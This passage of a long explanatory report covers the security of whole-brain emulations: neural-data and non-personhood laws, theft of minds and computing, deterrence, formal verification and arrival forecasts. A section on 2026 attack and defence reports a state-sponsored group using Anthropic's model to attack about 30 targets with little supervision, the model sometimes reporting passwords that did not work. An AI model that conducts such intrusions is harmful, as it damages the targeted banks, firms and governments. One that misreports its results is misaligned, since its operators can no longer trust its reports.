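| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

Monitoring reduces average theft only if the chance of a breach through the inspectors stays below 0.5% a year. Even then, it replaces many small thefts with a rare one that takes everybody at once. The table leaves out abuse by operators, such as Emma's treatment, which monitoring might reduce. It also leaves out abuse by the government. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a government might edit minds to make them loyal.

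Splitting the power to inspect would reduce the danger. A court, a regulator and an independent body could each hold part of the key to a machine, so that none could open it alone. The law could also limit regulators to inspecting large data centres unless they had a warrant. Inspectors would then miss some slow or well-hidden copies, but that seems better than giving one body permanent access to every computer.

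### Neural-data law in 2026

No country has a law written for human emulations. The nearest rules cover neural data (recordings from the nervous system), and many grew out of a campaign for "neurorights" such as mental privacy. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain data, and was the first country to do so, according to Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* ("Tech giants want to harvest your brain", 2026). In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one of its devices.

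In the United States, Colorado passed a neural-data law in 2024, and California soon followed. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) notes that most such state laws add neural data to an existing list of sensitive information, and argues that this is not enough. There is no comprehensive federal privacy law, but *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos) explains that the Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. If a company promised never to copy a customer's brain data and then did, the commission might have a case.

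Neural data laws like Colorado's and California's would probably cover the recordings of living brains that researchers use to tune an emulation, but they fit the emulation itself badly. Both states define neural data as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, and a microscope image of a slice of dead brain shows structure rather than activity. The person is also dead by then, and privacy laws mainly protect the living. A running emulation has activity, but a court would have to decide whether a simulated nervous system counts.

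The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues for rules based on what people do with brain data. Such rules could suit emulations better than rules based on the data's source, because a ban on extracting someone's private memories without consent could apply whether the data came from a headset, an implant or a microscope.

International rules are weaker. *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy* (Debnath, 2026) describes the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It is the first global standard of its kind, but it doesn't bind governments. *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (dpa-AFX, 2026) covers a later United Nations report warning that courts might one day use brain signals from a gaming headset as evidence against the wearer.

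An emulation would make that problem much worse. If police lawfully seized a server that held a suspect's saved state, they could start a copy and question it hundreds of times while the suspect remained silent. A court that saw the copy as a person might give it the same right to silence, but a court that saw it as a file might treat its answers like entries in a diary.

### Laws that deny personhood

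Several American states have already legislated on whether software can be a person. In law, a person is roughly anything that can hold rights or duties, so companies and ships can qualify. Idaho in 2022, and later Utah, barred personhood for AI, animals and nature (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Utah's law forbids any governmental entity, including the courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence or an inanimate object (Utah Legislature, 2024; Counsel Stack, 2026, *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101*). North Dakota legislators considered a similar ban in 2023 but replaced it with a general definition of "person" (Liebman, 2026).

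Tennessee's law is the clearest threat to emulations. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, it became law in April 2026 and excludes artificial intelligence, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. An emulation is a software program, so the law's plain wording excludes even a perfect emulation of a Tennessee resident. The Idaho and Utah laws are less clear, because a scanned human mind may not be "artificial intelligence", though a lawyer could still argue that it is an inanimate object, which those laws also exclude.

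More states may follow. The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly enough to include any software that can simulate humanlike thinking, and would declare it nonsentient. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it didn't become law. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports a proposal that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. That aim is reasonable, but a state could hold companies responsible for their software without deciding in advance that software can never be a victim.

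The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) finds that none of the laws and bills it surveyed had an expiry date or a process for scientific review. It suggests making legislators vote on such laws again after ten years, or whenever a scientific body reports that the evidence has changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

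In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against personhood for AI. They claim that present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems behave like swarms. The architecture argument is weaker against an emulation, which reproduces the causal structure of a human brain. The swarm argument applies better to emulations, since a clan of a million spurs also lacks an obvious boundary between one person and the next.

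The table shows how far ordinary American law might reach if an emulation isn't a person. No court has ruled on any of these cases.

| Harm | Neural-data law | Other existing law | What personhood could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies an emulation | Probably little | Hacking, a crime against the server's owner | A kidnapping charge |
| An operator makes a secret copy | Probably little | Perhaps a broken promise to a human customer | The emulation's own right to sue |
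| Someone forces a copy to work or tortures it | None | Probably none | Charges of slavery or assault |
| A thief questions a copy for a password | Some, if a living person's recordings are involved | Fraud, if the thief uses the password | The copy's right to refuse |
| A thief threatens a living human's copy | None | Extortion, against the human | Protection for the copy itself |

### Protection without personhood

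A legislature could protect emulations without making them full legal persons. Animals aren't legal persons in most places, but a human who tortures a dog can go to prison. A similar law could ban torturing emulations or running them without consent. Utah's statute might allow this, because the ban would place duties on humans without giving emulations the rights of a person.

Ana could also get some of Sandberg's protection through a company. A human friend could set up a company to own her server, and the company could sue anyone who broke in. The non-personhood laws of Idaho and Utah don't change companies' legal status. But Ana would depend on her friend, or on whoever inherited the company.

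Giving every instance full personhood would create new problems. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank on AI entities with limited liability. Because these entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can split a business among many of them and leave each with very little money. If the law required every digital person to keep 10,000 to pay for any harm it causes, a clan with 1 million could divide the money among 100 instances. Someone defrauded of 1 million by one instance could then collect only 10,000. Zucca also points out that a single defect can cause harm through every entity that runs on the same model. Similarly, a trick that works on one member of a clan could cause harm through all of them.

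This argument counts against giving each instance limited liability, but not against protecting each one from torture or unauthorised copying. A law could give every instance those protections and still let creditors collect members' debts from the clan's shared wealth, provided it didn't hold the clan liable for crimes a thief forced a stolen copy to commit.

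## Would insecure emulations make conflict more likely?

A law against running stolen minds doesn't bind a foreign government, which might want another country's computers more than its minds. Anyone who took over a data centre could delete the emulations there and run their own instead. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risks of emulation are closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers' processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

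### Stealing the computer

Criminals already steal processing time. In 2018 the security firm RedLock found that hackers had got into Tesla's cloud account and were using it to mine cryptocurrency. Another firm, Sysdig, estimated in 2022 that victims of such theft paid about $53 in cloud bills for every $1 the miners made.

Emulations would make stolen computers much more useful. If an emulation's work sells for 11 an hour and its hardware costs 10, a thief who steals only the mind keeps 1, but one who also steals the hardware keeps nearly 11. Low wages therefore don't protect computers the way they protect ordinary workers.

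Stolen computers would also give an attacker more attackers. A human gang that breaks into a thousand servers is no bigger than before, but a clan could fill those servers with copies of its best hacker. Suppose that each month a clan of N copies seizes enough computing to grow by a share s, while defenders take back a share d. The next month it has

N(1 + s − d)

copies. If s is 30% and d is 20%, a clan of 1,000 grows to about 3,100 in a year. If the two numbers are the other way round, it shrinks to about 280. A fairly small change in the balance between attack and defence can therefore decide whether the clan spreads or dies out. The growth would slow as the clan ran out of vulnerable computers, but by then it might hold a large share of them.

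### When conquest pays

Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's output. Someone who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and keep the output. If a country's 10 million emulations each produce $11 of output an hour, an attacker who replaces them with equally skilled copies of its own emulations gains $110 million an hour, minus the cost of power and repairs.

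Most human conquerors want to rule people rather than kill them, so occupation is a relevant comparison as well as massacre. The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers, including Nazi Germany in Western Europe, extracted a great deal from modern industrial economies. But they needed soldiers and police to do it, because people who have lost a war can still strike, hide or rebel. An attacker who has deleted the local emulations has nobody to guard and can replace them with emulations that are already loyal.

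Holding the computers would be harder than seizing them, because they would still be in the victim's territory, where somebody could cut the power. The victim could also keep its citizens' saved states offline and restart them once it had recovered the machines. Bostrom and Shulman expect that attackers could use cyberattacks to seize robots too, which would weaken these defences in a country that relied on robots as guards and electricians.

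They think countries may be less likely to attack immediately than to race to grow. A country's digital population and robots could multiply quickly, especially with access to unclaimed resources in space, until it was so far ahead that it could coerce the others with little loss to itself.

The speed of emulations could make peace harder to keep. Suppose a society suffers a war, a revolution or a mass seizure of property once a century. If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed and upheavals kept pace with them, there would be one about every five weeks, and a human would have to survive 800 of them to reach the age of 80. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace. Upheavals might not speed up that much, because moving an army or building a factory would still take physical time, though attacks on computers would have fewer such delays.

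### Shared flaws and doubtful attribution

Deterrence works when an attacker expects to lose more from retaliation than it gains from attacking. Let G be the gain from a successful attack, R the damage that retaliation would do, a the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker, and h the chance that the victim can still hit back. The attack is a bad bet if

a × h × R > G

The table assumes that the attack would gain 100 and that retaliation would cost the attacker 300.

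| Chance of identifying the attacker | Chance of being able to hit back | Attacker's expected loss | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 216 | No |
| 80% | 30% | 72 | Yes |
| 30% | 90% | 81 | Yes |

Shared software flaws reduce a victim's chance of retaliating. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that cyberattacks may be more advantageous when they hit many targets at once, and that rare, enormous attacks may account for much of the expected damage. If all of a country's emulations run the same software, one flaw could expose all of them, including those responsible for retaliating.

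Running emulations on several independently written systems would help deter attacks. Suppose each system has a 1% chance a year of a disastrous breach. The country loses 1% of its population a year on average whether it uses one system or ten, but ten systems are very unlikely to all fail together, so some emulations would survive to retaliate.

A secret flaw in a rival's software also loses its value once the rival repairs it, so a government that knows of one may strike during a crisis while the flaw still works. If both countries run the same software, repairing the flaw at home could reveal it to the rival.

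Attributing a cyberattack can take months even when it succeeds. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience more than 600 years in that time.

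Copying emulations would create a new way to frame a country for a cyberattack. Investigators often look at an attacker's tools, habits and mistakes to work out who was responsible. If a government attacked using stolen copies of another country's hackers, this evidence would point to the other country. *Hacker-AI and Cyberwar 2.0*, an online essay, argues that AI hacking could make war attractive by favoring whoever strikes first and making it easy to blame the innocent. That is a conjecture, and Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious. They write that attackers can sometimes be identified today, that nobody knows whether this will get harder, and that the world will be less stable if it does.

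Trinkunas and Lin (2026) have a similar worry about emerging technologies. If these can do what once required nuclear weapons, countries have more reason to strike first. More countries will also have them, and the technologies may impair leaders' judgement in a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin add that rivals may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance, though it isn't yet clear how.

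Defensive preparations could cause alarm. If a country made 10,000 copies of its best security engineer to check its own software, the same copies could also search for flaws in a rival's software. Running at a thousand times human speed, they could work for eleven months while the rival's human president slept for eight hours.

### Why earlier might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think the risk probably depends on the order in which the necessary research succeeds. Broadly, they expect emulation to be safer if it comes sooner, because computers would be slower then, which would make its effects more gradual.

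Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, makes a similar argument, mainly about AI, based on a talk he gave with Shulman. If the software is ready early, running one mind will take nearly all the computing the first project can afford, and the number of minds can grow only as fast as computers improve. If the software comes late, there will already be enough computing to run many minds, or very fast ones. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang" and notes that brain emulation could have one too. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, a twenty-year delay would let the same budget run 1,024 emulations on the first day instead of one.

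A rival that sees a few slow emulations has time to repair its systems or negotiate a treaty. It may not have that time if another country suddenly gains a thousand fast emulated hackers. Sandberg also warned that a sudden breakthrough would give the leader a large advantage and encourage everyone to neglect safety. In his later *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), he expected plenty of warning if computing power was the last obstacle, because emulations of smaller animals would already work.

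Eckersley and Sandberg's second conclusion is that scanning brains before anyone fully understands them may be safer, because more emulations could then start at once. Those emulations could be of many different people, so this need not conflict with wanting a gradual start. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning a brain and learning to model its parts as largely independent problems, so scientists could solve either one first. If laboratories had scanned 10,000 people by the time they learned to run a brain model, they could emulate 10,000 different people. If scanning was the last obstacle, Sandberg's model suggests that many emulations might be copies of a few people. That small group could gain a great deal of power, and copies of the same person would share the same weaknesses.

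The drawback of scanning first is that it makes neuroscience the last obstacle. According to Sandberg, a breakthrough could then come suddenly, perhaps after years of little apparent progress. A collection of 10,000 scans would also be an obvious target for theft. Eckersley and Sandberg describe this prediction as weaker than the first and more dependent on the scenario.

Third, they think that publishing research methods and software would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable".

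In a secure world, publishing the software would let many countries and companies run emulations, so no single group could easily dominate. Outsiders could also check the code for hidden functions. In an insecure world, publishing the software would let any thief use stolen computers to run emulated workers or soldiers. Keeping scans private would help only a little, because a thief needs just one, and Hanson expects some people to let anyone copy their scans.

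Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that computers can be made secure and tentatively recommend working towards emulation with open methods and free software.

### Attack and defence in 2026

AI now does much more of the work of breaking into computers and repairing them than it did in 2014, when people did most of it. QOSHE's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's technology to attack roughly 30 Western targets, including banks, technology companies and government bodies, with little human supervision. Anthropic announced in late 2025 that it had disrupted the campaign. It said that only a few of the break-ins had succeeded, and that its model had sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. A few months later, Anthropic said that a newer model, Mythos Preview, had independently found critical flaws in every major operating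 system and web browser.

Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that search software for planted flaws. The finalists found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

If both sides have equally good AI, defenders have an advantage because they can search a program for flaws before releasing it. But a patch protects only the computers it is installed on. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited, yet two months later the malware infected more than 200,000 computers. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack computers that haven't been patched.

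### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification could reduce the need for repairs. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly on all the inputs they specify, instead of testing it on many examples. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, for example, let a visitor send a web server a short message, state that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server returned the message and whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords and cryptographic keys. A proof that the program never reads beyond the end of a message would have ruled this out.

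Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make the work much cheaper. An AI may write nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI tries again, so people don't have to trust the AI.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's model Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes (Smith, *Claude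 Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs, once compiled, exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could not cover them all.

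This is a large advance, but it leaves most of an emulation's defences unproved. The proofs don't cover code that the test programs never run, and OSS-Fuzz contains more than 1,000 projects in all. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, but most servers use other chips. If an attacker tampers with the memory, as in the Battering RAM attack, the real machine no longer matches the model.

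A program can also never crash and still do what a thief wants. If someone logs in with an administrator's stolen password and requests Ana's saved state, the server may send it without any memory error. Engineers could prove stronger properties, such as that nobody can export a mind without its consent, but they would first have to define consent precisely enough for a computer to check.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that formally verifying software could replace the race to repair its flaws, though Galois has an interest in saying so because it sells this kind of work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers verification less risky for widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and recommends other defences for larger ones. The Linux kernel is far larger, at about 40 million lines, but the controller in Christiano's sealed home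 might be small enough to verify fully.

### Should emulation still come early and in the open?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that computers are deeply insecure, since one AI model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. This insecurity also looks more avoidable than before, because proofs that would once have taken experts years now take much less work to write. This modestly strengthens Eckersley and Sandberg's view that computers could be made secure. Until owners replace most of their old software, though, attackers may gain more from AI than defenders.

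The case for openness therefore depends on when someone publishes a working emulator. If one were published in 2026, the computing power to run it would still be fairly easy to steal. Publishing the earlier research is less dangerous, because a thief couldn't yet use it to run working emulations on stolen computers, and scientists could withhold the last steps until security improved.

The case for emulations arriving early is weaker than it was in 2014, because computers are no longer very slow. By 2025 the largest AI data centres had around 200,000 chips, enough to run about 200 emulations at human speed if each needs a thousand chips. Arriving early would also leave less time to verify the software that protects emulations. Waiting ten years might allow time to verify much of it, but if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the first project could then run 32 times as many emulations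 for the same money. Nobody has good enough estimates of either effect to say which matters more.

Other kinds of AI could shift the balance between attack and defense again before any emulation exists. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant argued that a highly capable AI would probably find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation. Such an AI could also defend emulations if its owners wanted it to.

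## When might whole-brain emulation arrive?

Engineers may need ten years or more to secure the computers that emulations would run on. Whether they get that long depends on several technologies, and nobody knows how hard some of these will be to develop. In 2014 Sandberg made a guess about each one and combined the guesses in a Monte Carlo simulation.

### Sandberg's model

The program generates 100,000 possible futures by drawing numbers at random. For each future it:

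1. draws the level of detail an emulation needs, which determines how many operations a second the computer must perform;
2. draws a budget for the computer of between $1 million and $1 billion;
3. draws a path for the price of computing, and finds the year when the budget first buys a fast enough computer;
4. draws a year, within three decades of 2014, when serious work on scanning whole brains begins;
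5. draws how long it then takes to develop the scanner, typically about ten years, and how long it takes to learn to turn a scan into a working model, which varies much more;
6. takes the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, as the arrival of emulation.

Suppose one run draws a requirement of 10²² operations a second and a budget of $100 million, so each dollar must buy 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a dollar bought 1.5 billion operations a second in 2014 and that number doubled every two years, the hardware would be ready after 16 doublings, in 2046. If research starts in 2025, and scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience 41, scanning is ready in 2037 and neuroscience in 2066. Emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2066. Sandberg's own price paths are S-shaped, with computing improving exponentially at first and then levelling off as it nears physical limits.

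If emulation ever comes, the model gives a 25% chance that it comes before 2053, 50% before 2064 and 75% before 2080. The chance before 2040 is 2.4%. Hardware arrives last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The condition "if emulation ever comes" makes a large difference, because in 20% of runs computing levels off before it is good enough. Counting those runs as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40%. This still assumes that a brain can be emulated, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate the probability that it can't.

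He also tried an older set of computing prices, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which computing improves exponentially forever.

| | Main version | Nordhaus data | Endless exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance before | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| 50% chance before | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| 75% chance before | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
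| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | Never |

With the Nordhaus data, the median arrival date among successful runs moves five years earlier, to 2059, but about half the runs now fail, so the overall chance of emulation by then is only about 25%. Assuming endless growth rather than growth that levels off delays the median by half a century, even though endless growth sounds more optimistic. The delay arises because a single exponential curve follows the average trend over many decades and misses the faster progress after 2000.

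Sandberg advised readers to be very skeptical of the predictions, since the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". It also leaves out the cost of energy, although in most runs an emulation needs far more energy than a living brain uses, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity production.

Alstott (2014) warned in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation requires and may overlook a slow one. For example, Sandberg's model has no separate date for recording the activity of living brains, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as one of three core capabilities. Leaving out a required technology can make a forecast too optimistic. If three technologies each have an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three are ready is 51%. With five, it is 33%.

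### How many emulations at once?

The arrival date matters less to security than what happens in the months after it. Sandberg uses "overshoot" to mean the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run when emulation arrives. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price could compete with a human worker.

If hardware arrives last, the first project can only just afford one emulation. Its budget is between $1 million and $1 billion, so the overshoot (the number of emulations that $1 million buys) is between 0.001 and 1. In the example above, the hardware was ready 20 years before the neuroscience. By 2066, the $100 million that would have bought one emulation 20 years earlier buys 1,024, so the overshoot is about 10.

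Much larger overshoots are possible. The top quarter of outcomes have at least several billion emulations per $1 million, and the top tenth have at least 10¹⁶. These outcomes require the brain to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough to come after computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

Large overshoots would also tend to come with little warning, because breakthroughs in neuroscience or scanning don't follow a steady trend as the falling price of computing does. The number of emulations could jump from none to thousands as soon as the first human model works, and a thief who stole a copy in the first week could also run thousands.

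### Brain maps and simulations in 2026

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, the only animal with a complete connectome was the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have since mapped several more nervous systems, all small.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Complete, for about ten worms | Crawls, but cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for a female brain and a male nervous system | Walks, grooms and responds to sugar, but cannot learn |
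| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way | Some eye movements and reactions to moving scenes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | About 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | All 86 billion neurons, with mostly guessed wiring |

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the map contains 166,000 neurons. The largest human sample mapped so far is less than a millionth of a brain.

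Simulations are further behind. Scientists have been trying to simulate the worm for more than 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. The most advanced version, BAAIWorm, moves like a worm, but the strengths of its neural connections never change. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons argues that the main obstacle is recording the worm's neurons, in response to critics who often cite the worm as evidence that emulation doesn't work. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its width every second, and the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves. This is a fair explanation of the delay, but it also shows that the easiest brain to map isn't necessarily the easiest to model.

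Attempts to emulate fly brains have gone better. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley built a model from the wiring of a female fly's brain and sent a simulated sugar signal into its taste neurons. The activity spread through the network much as it does in real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. The researchers had silenced most of the simulated brain so that it wouldn't interfere. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration in which the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it can't form memories.

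The human simulation in the table is much less impressive than its size suggests. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, at most a fifth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so the five minutes of brain activity it covered would take ten hours to run.

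### The cost of a map

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that the cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron to map a whole human brain for about $1 billion.

Between 1986 and 2024, the cost halved about every five years. At that rate, it would reach one cent in about 2090. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects a much faster fall, to about $1 by 2030.

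The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI is taking over the checking of traced neurons. A person can need 40 hours or more to correct the tracing software's mistakes in one mouse neuron. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER cuts this work by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. That would reduce 40 hours to half an hour, but at that rate a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still take 43 billion hours. Mapping a human brain therefore requires almost fully automatic checking.

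Scanning a human brain also requires a lot of equipment. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as 20 times its normal size, making the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain this way in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, even after improvements to current designs.

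### What a map leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons but very little of their chemistry. Two synapses can look the same but respond differently to the same signal because they contain different receptors. Expansion microscopy can help because researchers can wash the swollen tissue with dyes that mark particular proteins, but they can mark only a few proteins at a time.

Even a map that included every protein would show the brain at only a single moment. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals within milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections strengthen or weaken over hours and how new ones form over days and weeks. These changes depend partly on genes, hormones and sleep. Since scanning destroys the brain, nobody can map the same one twice to see what changed.

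A model without these rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn anything new. If the rules were slightly wrong, the model might gradually drift away from the original person, much as somebody can change after years on a drug.

A frozen emulation of a particular person would be a poor worker, but it might be enough for a thief to get a password. The thief wants only a few minutes of conversation about things the person already knew, and would rewind the copy afterwards anyway. Emulation could therefore put people's secrets at risk before it could offer anyone a longer life.

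Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing information, but they are hard to get. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth et al., 2013) named the two biggest uncertainties about emulation as tiny probes for recording inside living brains and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. The best optical methods now record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or about 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion readings a second, roughly 860,000 times as many.

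Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its activity, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. Nobody has shown that this works. A group called Aspirational Neuroscience offers $100,000 to anyone who can read one non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses, according to the podcast Brain Inspired. A winning entry would be good evidence that a map contains enough information for emulation. It would also suggest that thieves could one day search a stolen scan without running it.

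### Is hardware still the likely last obstacle?

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in most runs of Sandberg's model, but the 2025 report describes a shortage of experimental data as the main barrier now. Schons estimates that running a human brain with the simplest kind of model neuron would take about 20,000 GPUs. About a thousand could do the 10¹⁸ operations a second that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated, but many more are needed to hold all the connections in memory. At roughly $30,000 each, 20,000 GPUs would cost about $600 million, which is within the range of budgets in Sandberg's model.

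If simple neuron models are good enough, a very rich project could already buy the hardware, though it would still have trouble moving data between the chips fast enough. If each neuron needed a hundred times as much computing, and computing per dollar doubled every two years, the same project could afford the hardware about 13 years later, around 2040. Developing the necessary scanning technology and neuroscience could easily take longer.

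This makes a large overshoot more likely than it looked in 2014. If simple neuron models are enough but the other problems take until 2050, the same $600 million would buy about 4,100 emulations, or about seven per $1 million. The first emulations might then be cheap enough to compete with human workers and common enough to be worth stealing almost as soon as they existed.

### What other forecasters expect

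Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in their 2008 roadmap that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modeling the electrical activity of neurons was enough. Eth and colleagues asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They sketched four scenarios, and in the one they judged most likely, people develop emulation and use it fairly cooperatively.

Neuroscientists as a group are more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, including specialists in how the brain stores memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. But the median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that anyone could in theory build a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. The median predicted dates for successful emulation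 were about 2045 for worms, 2065 for mice and 2125 for humans.

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to be available before the other proposed methods of revival. The researchers didn't ask for a date, and they acknowledge that people who preserve brains for a living are likely to be optimistic about reviving them. If the respondents are right, some of the first people exposed to mind theft may already be in storage and unable to withdraw their consent.

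In late 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, based on 173 forecasters. Metaculus also gives a range of 2042 to 2207. Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a very small play-money market, gives a 38% chance, assuming nobody creates another kind of human-level AI first.

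Schons gives the earliest dates. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or young fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will greatly speed up the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry takes time.

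| Forecast | Who answered | What they were predicting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | One researcher, using a model | First human emulation, if it ever comes | Median 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | 312 neuroscientists | First successful human emulation | Median about 2125 |
| McKenzie and colleagues, 2025 | 22 biostasis practitioners | Whether emulation could ever revive people preserved by 2025 | Average 62% |
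| Metaculus, 2025 | 173 forecasters | First full emulation of a human brain | Median 2073 |
| Manifold | A few traders | Human emulation before 2053, without other human-level AI | 38% |
| Schons, 2026 | One researcher, after talking to more than 50 others | First human emulation, not of a particular person | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

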